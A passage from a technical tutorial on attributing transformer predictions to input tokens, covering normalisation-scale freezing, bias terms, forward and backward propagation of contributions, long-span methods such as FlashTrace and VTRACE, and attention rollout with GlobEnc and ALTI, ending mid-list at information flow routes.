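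Freezing the scale leaves out each token's effect on the scale. Suppose RMSNorm, with $\gamma$ at 1, receives the vector (3, 4), of which token 1 supplied (3, 0) and token 2 supplied (0, 4). The root mean square is 3.54 and the output is (0.85, 1.13). With the scale frozen, token 2 contributes nothing to the first entry. But if we remove token 2 and recompute the scale, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the output becomes (1.41, 0), so the first entry grows by two thirds.

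The frozen split can assign half of the output to a token whose intervention effect is zero. This happens when the stream is the sum of identical vectors from two tokens. Removing either token halves the stream, but RMSNorm scales it back up, so the output doesn't change.

For the final LayerNorm, we can write out what the frozen split misses. Let $r$ be the last residual stream and $c$ a part that we remove. A bar marks vectors after subtracting their mean, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scales with and without $c$. Then

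$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r)-\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r-c)=\gamma\odot\frac{\bar c}{\sigma}+\gamma\odot(\bar r-\bar c)\left(\frac1\sigma-\frac1{\sigma'}\right).$$

The first term is the frozen contribution of $c$. The second is the effect of rescaling everything else, so it can be large even when the scale changes little. If a head contributes 0.8 to a logit, the rest of the stream contributes 20, and removing the head lowers the scale by 2%, the rest's contribution rises by about 0.4. The logit therefore falls by about 0.4, half the head's frozen contribution.

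Errors of this size occur in practice. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and measured the effect with the final normalisation scale either frozen or recalculated. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the effect with the scale frozen differed from the recalculated effect, on average, by 49% of the recalculated effect's average size. This covers only the last normalisation, because they did not rerun anything before it.

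The 49% may overstate the error for questions about predictions, because Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct token alone rather than the difference between two logits. Chen and colleagues note that raw logits in GPT-2 are often around −100. A 1% change in scale would move such a logit by about 1, but much of that change would be shared by all tokens' logits and so wouldn't affect the probabilities.

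Some components seem to act mainly through the scale. Baroni and colleagues examined "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium, which write long vectors that change all logits by about the same amount. These neurons therefore have almost no effect on the prediction if the scale is frozen. If the scale can change, they lengthen the residual stream and so increase the divisor, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. Replacing the activation of each of the top three neurons with its average changed the original model's loss, but not the loss of a version without LayerNorm.

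### Models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with a constant, its average over a batch of text. This turns each LayerNorm into a linear map plus a bias. Replacing all the standard deviations at once broke the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. They also added a training penalty that kept the scales of different positions similar.

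Removing LayerNorm only slightly raised cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of performance, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. A control copy of each model had the same number of extra training steps but kept LayerNorm. The losses below are for a filtered part of the Pile, a large text collection.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Further training, LayerNorm kept | Further training, LayerNorm removed |
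|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss rose by between 0.025 and 0.096 compared with the originals. A rise of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on a typical prediction. On OpenWebText, the dataset used for the further training, removal raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067 relative to the control.

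The filtered results leave out one failure, because the filter excludes sequences with tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in OpenWebText. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss was 130.2 without LayerNorm, against 2.44 for the original model. The median was almost unchanged, at 1.09 against 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused the increase in the average. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, and longer training didn't close the remaining gap in loss.

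In these models the scale is the same constant for every input, so treating it as fixed is no longer an assumption about one run. The error in the heads' direct effects therefore fell from 49% to zero. Attribution patching, a related method, uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with the one from another prompt. But on 480 prompts of the Alice-and-Bob type, Baroni and colleagues found its estimates about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model probably limit the method, which leaves the softmax and the MLP blocks as the likely causes.

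Freezing the LayerNorm scale gives poor estimates of individual direct effects in an ordinary model, but removing LayerNorm doesn't make the whole network easy to approximate. Removing it also changes the model, so results may not carry over to the original. For example, the first token's residual stream no longer has several times the norm of the others. Baroni and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on more recent architectures.

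### Terms that belong to no token

GPT-2 and BERT have bias vectors in their attention and MLP blocks, and LayerNorm adds its shift $\beta$. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, keep them apart from the tokens. At every position they carry one extra vector $b_i^l$ alongside the contributions of the source tokens:

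$$x_i^l=\sum_{k\le i}x_{i\leftarrow k}^l+b_i^l ,$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^l$ is the part at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. The extra vector starts at zero. It passes through the same frozen attention and normalisation as the other parts, and it also collects each new bias on the way. When Oh and Schuler estimate a token's importance, they subtract that token's part from the logits and leave the bias term in place.

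The bias term is separate from the tokens' contributions, but it still depends on the text. Attention weights add up to 1, so the attention pattern does not change how a head transforms a vector that is the same at every position. Normalisation then divides the accumulated term at each position by that position's own scale, which depends on the whole stream. The final bias term therefore varies from one prompt to the next, even though every vector that went into it is a fixed parameter.

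Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, divide the biases among the tokens instead, so that the token contributions alone add up to the output. If $z_k$ is token $k$'s part before adding a bias $b$, its share of the bias is

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b^{\top}z_k|}{\sum_m|b^{\top}z_m|},$$

and its part becomes $z_k+\omega_k b$. Tokens with long vectors that line up with the bias get most of it. Modarressi and colleagues decided against using the angle alone, because a padding token with almost no vector could then receive a large share.

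Let $b=(2,0)$, with $z_1=(3,1)$ and $z_2=(-1,4)$. The dot products with $b$ are 6 and −2, so the shares, which use absolute values, are 0.75 and 0.25. Token 2 receives a quarter of the bias even though its dot product with the bias is negative. The new parts, (4.5, 1) and (−0.5, 4), add up to the full output of (4, 5). But the shares depend on the token vectors, so a token's new part is no longer a fixed linear function of its old one. The method therefore preserves completeness but not exact factorisation. Oh and Schuler preserve both by keeping the bias as a separate term.

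Including the biases seems to make little difference to how tokens are ranked. In tests on BERT classifiers, Modarressi and colleagues found that it had only a slight effect on how well the scores identified important tokens. In one example, it kept the tokens in the same order but moved the zero point, which changed which tokens appeared to count for or against the predicted label. Readers therefore need to know how the biases were handled to interpret the signs of the scores. This is mostly not an issue for Llama models, because they have no such bias vectors and RMSNorm has no shift.

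The table lists each component with the quantities to freeze, using "exact" in the sense defined earlier.

| Component | What is frozen | Is the split exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Nothing | Yes |
| Sum over heads | Nothing | Yes |
| Attention output, through values | Attention weights | Yes, but changes in the weights get no credit |
| Attention score | The query or the key | Yes for either side; using both counts the score twice |
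| Softmax, by its tangent | Slopes at the actual scores | No, since the constant left over varies with the input |
| LayerNorm | Standard deviation of the undivided vector | Yes, with $\beta$ as a bias |
| RMSNorm | Root mean square of the undivided vector | Yes |
| Biases as a separate term | Nothing further | Yes |
| Biases shared by absolute dot product | Nothing further | No, though the parts add up |
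| MLP block | A straight line in place of the activation function | Depends on the rule, and the rule is a choice |

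## Carrying contributions through all layers in linear time

With attention weights and normalisation scales frozen, each attention layer applies a fixed linear map to the streams at all positions. Composing linear maps gives another linear map, so the exact split within one layer extends to a stack of attention layers. If the model also has MLP blocks, carrying the split through them requires a rule for dividing each block's output among the tokens. The methods below use different rules.

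### One matrix per layer

Let $\mathbf x^{l}$ be the streams at all $N$ positions after layer $l$, stacked into one column of length $Nd$. The blocks $T_{ij}^{l}$, with the frozen normalisation scales multiplied into the head terms, form one large matrix $\mathbf T^{l}$. For a model with only attention blocks and no biases,

$$\mathbf x^{L}=\mathbf T^{L}\,\mathbf T^{L-1}\cdots\mathbf T^{1}\,\mathbf x^{0}.$$

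The block in row $i$ and column $k$ of this product is a $d\times d$ matrix that turns the embedding of token $k$ into its contribution at position $i$ after the last layer. The product changes with the prompt because the matrices contain the attention weights of one run.

We can add a second layer to the two-token example. Its head has a value-output map that multiplies by 1, and position 2 puts a weight of 0.5 on each position. With the residual path included, the layer's matrix has rows [2, 0] and [0.5, 1.5]. Multiplying it by the matrix of the first layer gives

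$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0.5&1.5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1.4&0\\0.3&1.1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2.8&0\\1.15&1.65\end{bmatrix}.$$

The inputs were 2 and 1, so position 2 ends at $1.15\cdot 2+1.65\cdot 1=3.95$, with 2.3 from token 1 and 1.65 from token 2.

Splitting only the second layer would give a different answer. That layer's inputs are 2.8 at position 1 and 1.7 at position 2, so the split would attribute 1.4 to position 1 and 2.55 to position 2. But 0.9 of the 2.55 came from token 1 through the first layer, and the product attributes it to token 1.

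Each layer's matrix is a sum of the residual path and one term per head. If we multiply out the product, we get one term for every way of choosing either the residual path or a head in each layer. The example has two layers with one head each, which makes four combinations:

| Combination | from token 1 | from token 2 | Total at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual path in both layers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
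| Head in layer 1, then residual path | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Residual path, then head in layer 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heads in both layers | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 1.65 | 3.95 |

With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, there are $(H+1)^L$ combinations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about $2.3\times10^{13}$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about $4\times10^{48}$.

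We can compute the total contribution without listing every combination of heads. After the first layer, a single number, 0.6, contains everything that has reached position 2 from token 1, and the second layer multiplies that number once. In a larger model, the number becomes a single vector, however many combinations of heads contributed to it. Multiplying layer by layer therefore takes 12 steps for a 12-layer model, and the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. However, we see only the sum, so we miss large contributions that cancel each other.

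With 1,000 tokens and streams of length 4,096, the full product would have about 4.1 million rows and as many columns, so nobody computes it for a real model. Instead, we multiply the layer matrices into something smaller, starting from either the inputs or the prediction we want to explain.

### Forward from every token

A *decomposed forward pass* starts from the inputs and keeps a separate vector for each source token at every position:

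1. Run the model once and store its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Give every position one vector per source token. At position $k$, the vector for token $k$ is its embedding. All the others start at zero.
3. In each layer, put each token's vectors through the attention block separately, using the stored weights and scales, and add the result to what that token already had at each position.
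4. After the last layer, apply the frozen final scale and take the dot product of each vector at the target position with the unembedding vector of the predicted token.

In the notation used for biases, where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}$ is the part at position $i$ that comes from token $k$, step 3 is

$$x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\,l}=x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\,l-1}+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\tilde x_{j\leftarrow k}^{\,l-1}.$$

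The tilde marks a part normalised with the frozen scale. After the first layer in the two-token example, position 1 holds the parts (2.8, 0) and position 2 holds (0.6, 1.1). After the second layer, position 2 holds $0.5\,(2.8,0)+1.5\,(0.6,1.1)=(2.3,1.65)$.

Oh and Schuler, and Modarressi and colleagues in DecompX, carry contributions through the layers this way. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to recent decoders, with a rule that also divides the MLP outputs. The parts at each position add up to the original stream at every layer, so a programmer can check the code by comparing their sum with the stream. In one example from the paper, the model produces "Germany" after a prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin. The word "capital" receives a score of 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14.

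The parts can also be the outputs of individual heads or neurons, which Hong and colleagues follow starting from a middle layer. Because every position keeps its parts at every layer, they can also measure contributions to directions other than the unembedding vector. For example, they trained a linear classifier to detect false statements from the residual stream, then took the dot product of each token's part with the classifier's direction to find which words in the prompt had triggered it.

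The method stores $N$ vectors at each of $N$ positions. For 1,000 tokens and streams of length 4,096, that is about 4.1 billion numbers per layer, or 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 4.1 million numbers for the ordinary stream. Almost half of the parts in a decoder are zero, because a token can't affect earlier positions, and we can discard a layer's parts once we have computed the next layer's. The method also takes more arithmetic, because each source token needs its own pass through the value-output maps and the attention weights. The attention step alone takes on the order of $N^3d$ operations per layer, compared with $N^2d$ in an ordinary run, so the total computation grows linearly with depth and cubically with sequence length.

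Tracking groups of tokens instead of individual tokens saves memory and time. If a researcher only needs to know which of 20 sentences mattered, 20 vectors per position are enough. In an attention-only model, a sentence's contribution is exactly the sum of its tokens' contributions.

### Backward from one prediction

Most attribution questions concern one prediction, and then most of those 4.1 billion numbers are unnecessary. *Target propagation* starts at the other end of the product. Let $\mathbf t^{L}$ be a column of length $Nd$ that holds the predicted token's unembedding vector at the target position, multiplied by the frozen final scale, and zeros elsewhere. We then go down through the layers and finish with a dot product for each source token $k$:

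$$\mathbf t^{\,l-1}=(\mathbf T^{l})^{\top}\,\mathbf t^{\,l},\qquad \text{contribution of token }k=(x_k^{0})^{\top}t_k^{0}.$$

As an algorithm:

1. Run the model once and store its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Place the target vector at the target position and a zero vector at every other position.
3. From the last layer to the first, send each position's vector back to the positions it read. On the way, multiply it by the same attention weight and by the transpose of the value-output map. Add what arrives to the vector already there.
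4. Take the dot product of the vector at each position with that token's embedding.

For position 2 in the example, the target starts as (0, 1). The second layer turns it into (0.5, 1.5), and the first layer turns that into (1.15, 1.65). Multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 2.3 and 1.65, the same contributions as before. This calculation carries only one number per position. In a real model, it carries one vector per position, or 4.1 million numbers for the 1,000-token prompt.

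The vector that arrives at the bottom is the gradient of the logit in the frozen model, so standard software for training neural networks can compute it if we treat the attention weights and scales as constants. The final dot product is gradient × input, which satisfies completeness here because the frozen attention-only model is linear.

Jantsch and colleagues built Layer-wise Target Propagation on this scheme, for models with gated MLPs. At each layer, they send the target back first through the MLP block, giving half the weight to each of its two branches, and then through the attention heads. Unlike the value-based matrices above, their backward map also includes the query and key routes, through the softmax tangent. It is still a fixed matrix at each layer, so the same transposing method applies.

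They call the backward step an inverse and write it as $f^{-1}$, but their derivation takes a gradient, which is the transpose of the linearised map. An inverse would instead find the input that produces a given output. Applying the inverses of the two layer matrices to the target (0, 1) would give (0, 0.61), and so no credit to token 1.

The same backward pass also scores internal components. It gives a target vector $t_i$ for each position at every layer, and a head's score at position $i$ is the dot product of its output there with the $t_i$ for the stream it wrote to. This target vector includes the linearised effect of later layers on the head's output, which direct logit attribution leaves out because it uses the unembedding vector itself at every layer.

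The MLP rule must provide a fixed matrix for each block if contributions are carried backward, because the backward pass uses that matrix's transpose. Carrying them forward requires only some way to divide the block's output among the parts. DePass divides a neuron's output according to how the tokens' parts compare with one another, which no fixed matrix can reproduce.

### What the cost is linear in

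The two directions suit different questions, and neither is efficient in every respect. In the table, $N$ is the number of tokens, and each source token has its own part.

| | Decomposed forward pass | Target propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at each position | $N$ | 1 |
| Numbers per layer for $N=1{,}000$, $d=4{,}096$ | 4.1 billion | 4.1 million |
| Growth with depth | Linear | Linear |
| Growth with sequence length | Cubic | Quadratic |
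| One more component to score | One more vector at every position | One more dot product |
| One more target to explain | One more dot product per source token | One more backward pass |

Jantsch and colleagues describe their method as taking constant time in the number of components. Apart from the final dot products, one backward pass covers all of them. Activation patching, which replaces a component's output and reruns the model, needs a forward pass for each component, so the saving is large for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads and about 14,000 neurons in each MLP block. The time still grows with sequence length. For 1,000 tokens, each head has about 500,000 attention weights, and a method that uses all of them has to process each one. The arithmetic is therefore quadratic in sequence length when attention is dense, meaning that each position attends to all earlier ones.

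On Llama 3.1 8B, target propagation took 5.0 seconds on short factual prompts, while activation patching and DePass each took 14.9 seconds. On the much longer question-answering passages from the SQuAD dataset, target propagation took 129 seconds, about 40 times faster than activation patching (5,371 seconds) and DePass (5,452 seconds).

Peak memory was nearly the same for all three on the longer passages, between 15.6 and 17.5 gigabytes, with target propagation using slightly more than the other two. This is consistent with the thousandfold difference in the table because DePass processes the parts in batches when there are too many to hold in memory, which increases running time instead. Target propagation also needs extra memory, because its backward pass uses stored activations from every layer.

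The advantage shrinks as the number of targets grows. One backward pass can explain a sum of targets, since the calculation is linear in the target vector. For the logit of "Paris" minus that of "London", we start from the difference of their unembedding vectors. We can also place a target at several positions at once, but the pass then returns each token's contribution to the total, not to each prediction. To explain the prediction at every position separately, we need $N$ backward passes, each taking quadratic time, so the total time is cubic again. To explain the logits of the whole vocabulary at one position, it is far easier to run the forward decomposition once and multiply its $N$ parts by the unembedding matrix.

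### A long answer as one target

This problem is much larger for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They can produce thousands of tokens, and a researcher may want to explain a whole answer or stretch of reasoning. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlashTrace, a method designed for this case that explains a span of $M$ target tokens together.

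The saving comes from a fact about attention noted earlier: for a given weight, every position that reads "France" receives the same vector from it. If $S$ is the set of positions in the span, then for one head

$$\sum_{i\in S}a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j=\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_{ij}\Big)W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

If three target positions attend to "France" with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, we add the weights to get 0.9 and compute the mapped vector once. With $M$ target tokens and vectors of length $d$, scoring the positions separately would take about $M\times d$ operations per source token in each layer, while summing the weights first takes about $M+d$. For $M=5{,}000$ and $d=4{,}096$, that is about 9,100 operations instead of 20 million.

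In their conference abstract, Pan and colleagues say this reduces computation from quadratic to linear in the sequence length. That holds only if we ignore the $M\times N$ additions of attention weights per head, which they treat as negligible in practice because each one sums only two numbers. But for a span of 5,000 tokens, $M$ is the larger term in $M+d$. The computation for the model's initial run and the memory for storing its attention weights also grow quadratically. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, recomputing the weights when needed lowered peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but made the method 42% slower.

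FlashTrace scores each summed vector by how much shorter the span's total vector would be without it. Length here means the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and negative scores are set to zero. The scores therefore don't add up to a logit. FlashTrace scores each layer separately and adds the normalised scores instead of multiplying the layers together, so a middle layer's credit goes to the position it read. In the two-token example, the 0.9 that had moved from token 1 to position 2 would stay with position 2.

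FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on the length of the target. With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token target, it took under 20 seconds on a five-GPU node. The fastest other method in that test, information flow routes, which handles one target token at a time, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times. The gap was much smaller on question answering with a 4,096-token context, where FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and information flow routes took 12.7. AttnLRP was faster than both, at 2.6 seconds.

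### Credit that stops at the reasoning

A second difficulty is that after long reasoning, the answer mostly depends on the last few steps, so an attribution method gives them most of the credit and the original question little. In a pilot test with Qwen-3 8B, the reasoning tokens' share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The pilot used a single example, so the figures are only an illustration.

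FlashTrace follows the credit backward in hops. The first hop scores all earlier tokens with the answer as the target. The second uses the reasoning tokens as the target, each weighted by its score from the first hop. Suppose the first hop gives 10% of the credit to the question and 90% to the reasoning, and the second hop gives 40% of its credit to the question. The question then has $0.1+0.9\cdot0.4=0.46$ of the credit, and the other 0.54 is still on the reasoning tokens. Further hops would pass on more of it, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra hop in their main experiments.

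They also compared this with an exhaustive version that treats every reasoning token as a separate target at each hop. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive version took 11.2, about 16 times as long. The exhaustive version ranked tokens slightly better, so adding the targets together makes the ranking slightly less accurate. This may be because two target vectors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, which they mention but did not observe causing harm.

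It is less clear how much the hops themselves improve the ranking. In a deletion test, the experimenter masks the highest-ranked input tokens first and measures the area under the curve of the model's remaining probability. A smaller area means a better ranking. On multi-step questions, the area was 0.127 with no extra hop, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues write that the first hop significantly improves the result, but these numbers don't support that. The hops did move credit from the reasoning to the question, but the test ranks only input tokens, so this changes the result only if it changes their order.

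### All routes through the text

Tracing only a limited number of hops can miss influence that passes through many intermediate tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VTRACE, a method for models that take both images and text. These models turn image patches into vectors and process them like tokens.

VTRACE first builds a table $W$ with one number for each pair of tokens. The entry $W_{ij}$ measures how far the vectors that attention carries from an earlier token $i$ to token $j$ point in the same direction as the attention block's whole output at $j$. Before measuring this, VTRACE subtracts from each value vector the average for its token type (image patch or text token), so that $W_{ij}$ reflects only what distinguishes token $i$ from others of its type. It then sets negative results to zero and averages over the layers. Dividing the table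 by its largest entry gives $\widehat W$.

The powers of $\widehat W$ then count routes. An entry of $\widehat W^2$ sums over all routes with one intermediate token, an entry of $\widehat W^3$ over all routes with two, and so on. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the total is

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}\widehat W^{T-1}=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I .$$

The factor $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of long routes, but Yuan and colleagues leave it at 1. The sum stops at $T-1$ because every step leads to a later token. Suppose an image patch has a direct score of 0.1 for the answer and 0.5 for the word "badge" in the reasoning, and "badge" has a score of 0.8 for the answer. The patch's total score for the answer is $0.1+0.5\cdot0.8=0.5$.

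Like the product over layers, this calculation avoids listing the routes. There are $2^{998}$ routes between the first and last of 1,000 tokens, because a route can include or skip each token in between. For a single target, the triangular form of the table would allow a solution in about $T^2$ steps, where $T$ is the sequence length. Yuan and colleagues instead invert the whole matrix, which takes on the order of $T^3$ steps but gives the totals for every target. Explaining one span took 0.24 seconds, and explaining all generated tokens took 0.26 seconds. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP used 87 GB.

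In one of their examples, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct scores rank its patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest route raises it to 51st, and summing all routes raises it to 2nd. On average, removing the routes worsened the deletion score for image and text tokens together from 0.187 to 0.273. This is a much larger difference than FlashTrace's extra hop made, but the two methods start from different pairwise scores, and Yuan and colleagues tested on image questions. VTRACE's final ranking also relies on three extra runs, with the image, the text or both masked, to balance the image and text scores.

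Averaging over layers discards the layer in which each step took place, so the sum in the closed formula includes routes that the network could not have used. If information moves from the patch to "badge" in layer 20 and from "badge" to the answer in layer 3, the table joins the two steps into one route, although a head in layer 3 can't use the output of a head in layer 20. The product over layers excludes such routes because it applies the layers in order.

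## Reducing each layer to a table of weights: attention rollout and its successors

An older family of methods saves computation by keeping a single number for each pair of positions instead of a contribution vector. Each layer becomes an $N\times N$ table of non-negative numbers, and multiplying the tables gives one score per source token. For 1,000 tokens, a table has a million entries, compared with 4.1 billion numbers per layer in a decomposed forward pass. But the tables discard the directions of the vectors, so their product is not an exact split of the output.

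### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the best-known version, attention rollout. It averages a layer's attention patterns over the heads, mixes the average $\bar A^{l}$ in equal parts with the identity matrix, and multiplies the results:

$$B^{l}=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12\bar A^{l},\qquad R=B^{L}B^{L-1}\cdots B^{1}.$$

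The entry $R_{nk}$ is the score of token $k$ at position $n$. The equal mix of $I$ and $\bar A$ comes from writing the attention block with its residual path as $(I+\bar A)X$ and halving the matrix $I+\bar A$ so that each row sums to 1. This leaves out the value-output maps, as if every head passed on its input vectors unchanged.

In the two-token example from the previous section, position 2 has attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first layer and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Rollout gives

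$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.375&0.625\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.53&0.47\end{bmatrix}.$$

So token 1 gets 53% of the credit at position 2. Its share of the exact contributions, 2.3 and 1.65, is 58%, which is close to 53% only by chance. If the first head's value-output map multiplied by −0.4 instead of 0.4, with the same attention weights, token 1's exact contribution would fall to −0.3, but rollout would still give it 53%.

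Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the entries of these tables as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the target position. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example, token 1 has two routes, with capacities of 0.25 and 0.375, so its score is 0.625. Token 2 has the same score from a single route with a capacity of 0.625. The scores add up to more than 1 because each token's score is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

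Abnar and Zuidema report that, for $L$ layers and $N$ tokens, computation grows with $LN^2$ for rollout and $L^2N^4$ for flow. Doubling the prompt length therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, dismisses attention flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

The first tests gave mixed results. In a small model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. In a sentiment classifier, the scores' correlation with input gradients was only 0.13. Both models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in decoders both methods would favour early tokens, which more positions can attend to.

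Neither method uses the predicted token. After "The capital of France is", rollout gives "France" the same score whether we want to explain the logit of "Paris" or of "London". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which still uses the equal mix, notes the same limit for image classes. As a workaround, *AtMan* appended the target text to the prompt and averaged the attention from those positions. The scores then depend on the target text, but not on the probability the model assigned to it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for propagation through the rollout tables, not for the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

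### What a table of positive numbers loses

Suppose the first layer copies token 1 to positions 2 and 3. In the second layer, one head attends to position 2 and delivers a vector $v$ from token 1 to position 4, while another attends to position 3 and delivers $-v$ from the same token. The two vectors cancel, so token 1 contributes nothing to position 4 along these routes.

A table of non-negative weights can't represent this cancellation. Suppose token 1 has a share of 0.5 at each of positions 2 and 3, and position 4 takes 0.4 of its credit from each of them. Multiplying the tables gives token 1 a score of $0.4\cdot0.5+0.4\cdot0.5=0.4$, which looks like a strong influence. Measuring the entries more accurately doesn't help, because non-negative numbers can't cancel. Carrying vectors through the layers does, because it adds $v$ and $-v$ before measuring any length.

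Reducing a layer to a table also assumes that a position passes on its parts in fixed proportions, whichever head reads it next. But a head reads only some directions of the stream. Suppose 90% of the stream at "France" comes from "France" and 10% from "capital". If the directions a head reads carry information only from "capital", everything it moves comes from "capital", but the table still assigns 90% of the credit to "France".

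### Better entries: GlobEnc and ALTI

GlobEnc, introduced earlier for its comparison of residual shares, fills each layer's table with the lengths of the contribution vectors, then multiplies the tables as rollout does. BERT normalises twice in each layer, after the attention block and after the MLP. GlobEnc measures the vectors after both steps, with the scales frozen. It omits the MLP's output, although the MLP still affects the second scale.

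Small changes in what the tables measured had large effects on their rank correlation with gradient × input. In the sentiment classifier, measuring the residual path had raised the correlation to 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, while adding both raised it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have unusually large or small learned scales, and that the two normalisations tend to scale these dimensions in opposite directions. They suspect that the effects partly cancel when both are included.

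Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced lengths with a measure of how close each contribution is to the block's output. Their method, ALTI, computes

$$c_{ij}\;\propto\;\max\big(0,\;\lVert u_i\rVert_1-\lVert u_i-T_{ij}x_j\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and each row is rescaled to sum to 1. For BERT, $u_i$ and $T_{ij}x_j$ are taken after the first normalisation. The distance takes direction into account, which a length does not. Absolute values also give less weight than squares to the few dimensions with extreme values.

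With a single dimension, an output of 4 made of parts 3 and 1 gives scores of 3 and 1, which match the parts. A part with the opposite sign to the output gets zero. The rule gives strange results when large parts nearly cancel. Parts of 10, −9 and 1 add up to 2, and their scores before the cut-off are −6, −9 and 1, so the smallest part gets 100% of the weight, whereas weighting by vector length would give it 5%. In a real model, the differences are summed over hundreds of dimensions before the cut-off, which should make such extreme results rarer.

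Ferrando and colleagues tested each method on film reviews by removing the tokens it ranked highest and measuring the average fall in BERT's predicted probability. The fall was 0.15 with lengths, 0.29 with Euclidean distance and 0.31 with distance based on absolute values, so using distance instead of length mattered much more than the choice of norm. Including the second normalisation made almost no difference, unlike in GlobEnc.

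Plain lengths sometimes work better than distances. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) adapted these scores to Mamba, a type of model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. On a sequence-copying task, where the correct source of each token is known, plain lengths identified the sources best in Mamba-2, with an area under the curve of 0.98 against 0.85 for ALTI. The architecture is different and the task is artificial, but the result is a reason to test the choice of entry for each new setting.

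### ALTI-Logit: a sign and a target

GlobEnc and ALTI both explain how a final vector was mixed, and not why the model preferred one token to another. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, addressed this with ALTI-Logit. Let $q_{nj}^{l}$ be the vector that the heads of layer $l$ carry from position $j$ to the target position $n$, and $M^{l-1}$ the product of the ALTI tables below that layer. The score of token $k$ is

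$$\sum_l\sum_{j\le n}\big(r_w^{\top}q_{nj}^{l}\big)\,M_{jk}^{\,l-1}.$$

The dot product is the amount that layer $l$ adds directly to the logit of $w$ from position $j$, and it can be negative. The table then divides this amount among the source tokens. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the predicted word, "time". If "upon" makes up half of the stream at the first position and a quarter at the second, "upon" gets a score of $10\cdot\frac12+4\cdot\frac14=6$.

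As with logits, we can subtract one candidate token's scores from another's. Because each row of $M$ sums to 1, the scores over all input tokens add up to the attention blocks' direct contribution to the logit, ignoring biases. This sum excludes the direct contributions of the MLPs and the target position's own embedding.

The sign fixes the cancellation example if $v$ and $-v$ are added at the target position, because their dot products with the unembedding vector cancel. It doesn't help if they are added at an earlier position and a later head moves that position's stream to the target, because $M$ still records two positive shares at the earlier position.

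Ferrando and colleagues compared the scores with the words that grammar requires a model to use, such as "report" when choosing between "has" and "have". On average, the scores did about as well without the tables, treating each position as its own token. The tables helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction. This test measures agreement with grammar, but a model could get the verb right by relying on other words.

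### Information flow routes: keeping only the strong edges

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's proximity score without multiplying the tables. Instead, they extract a graph for each prediction:

1. Start at the final vector of the target position.
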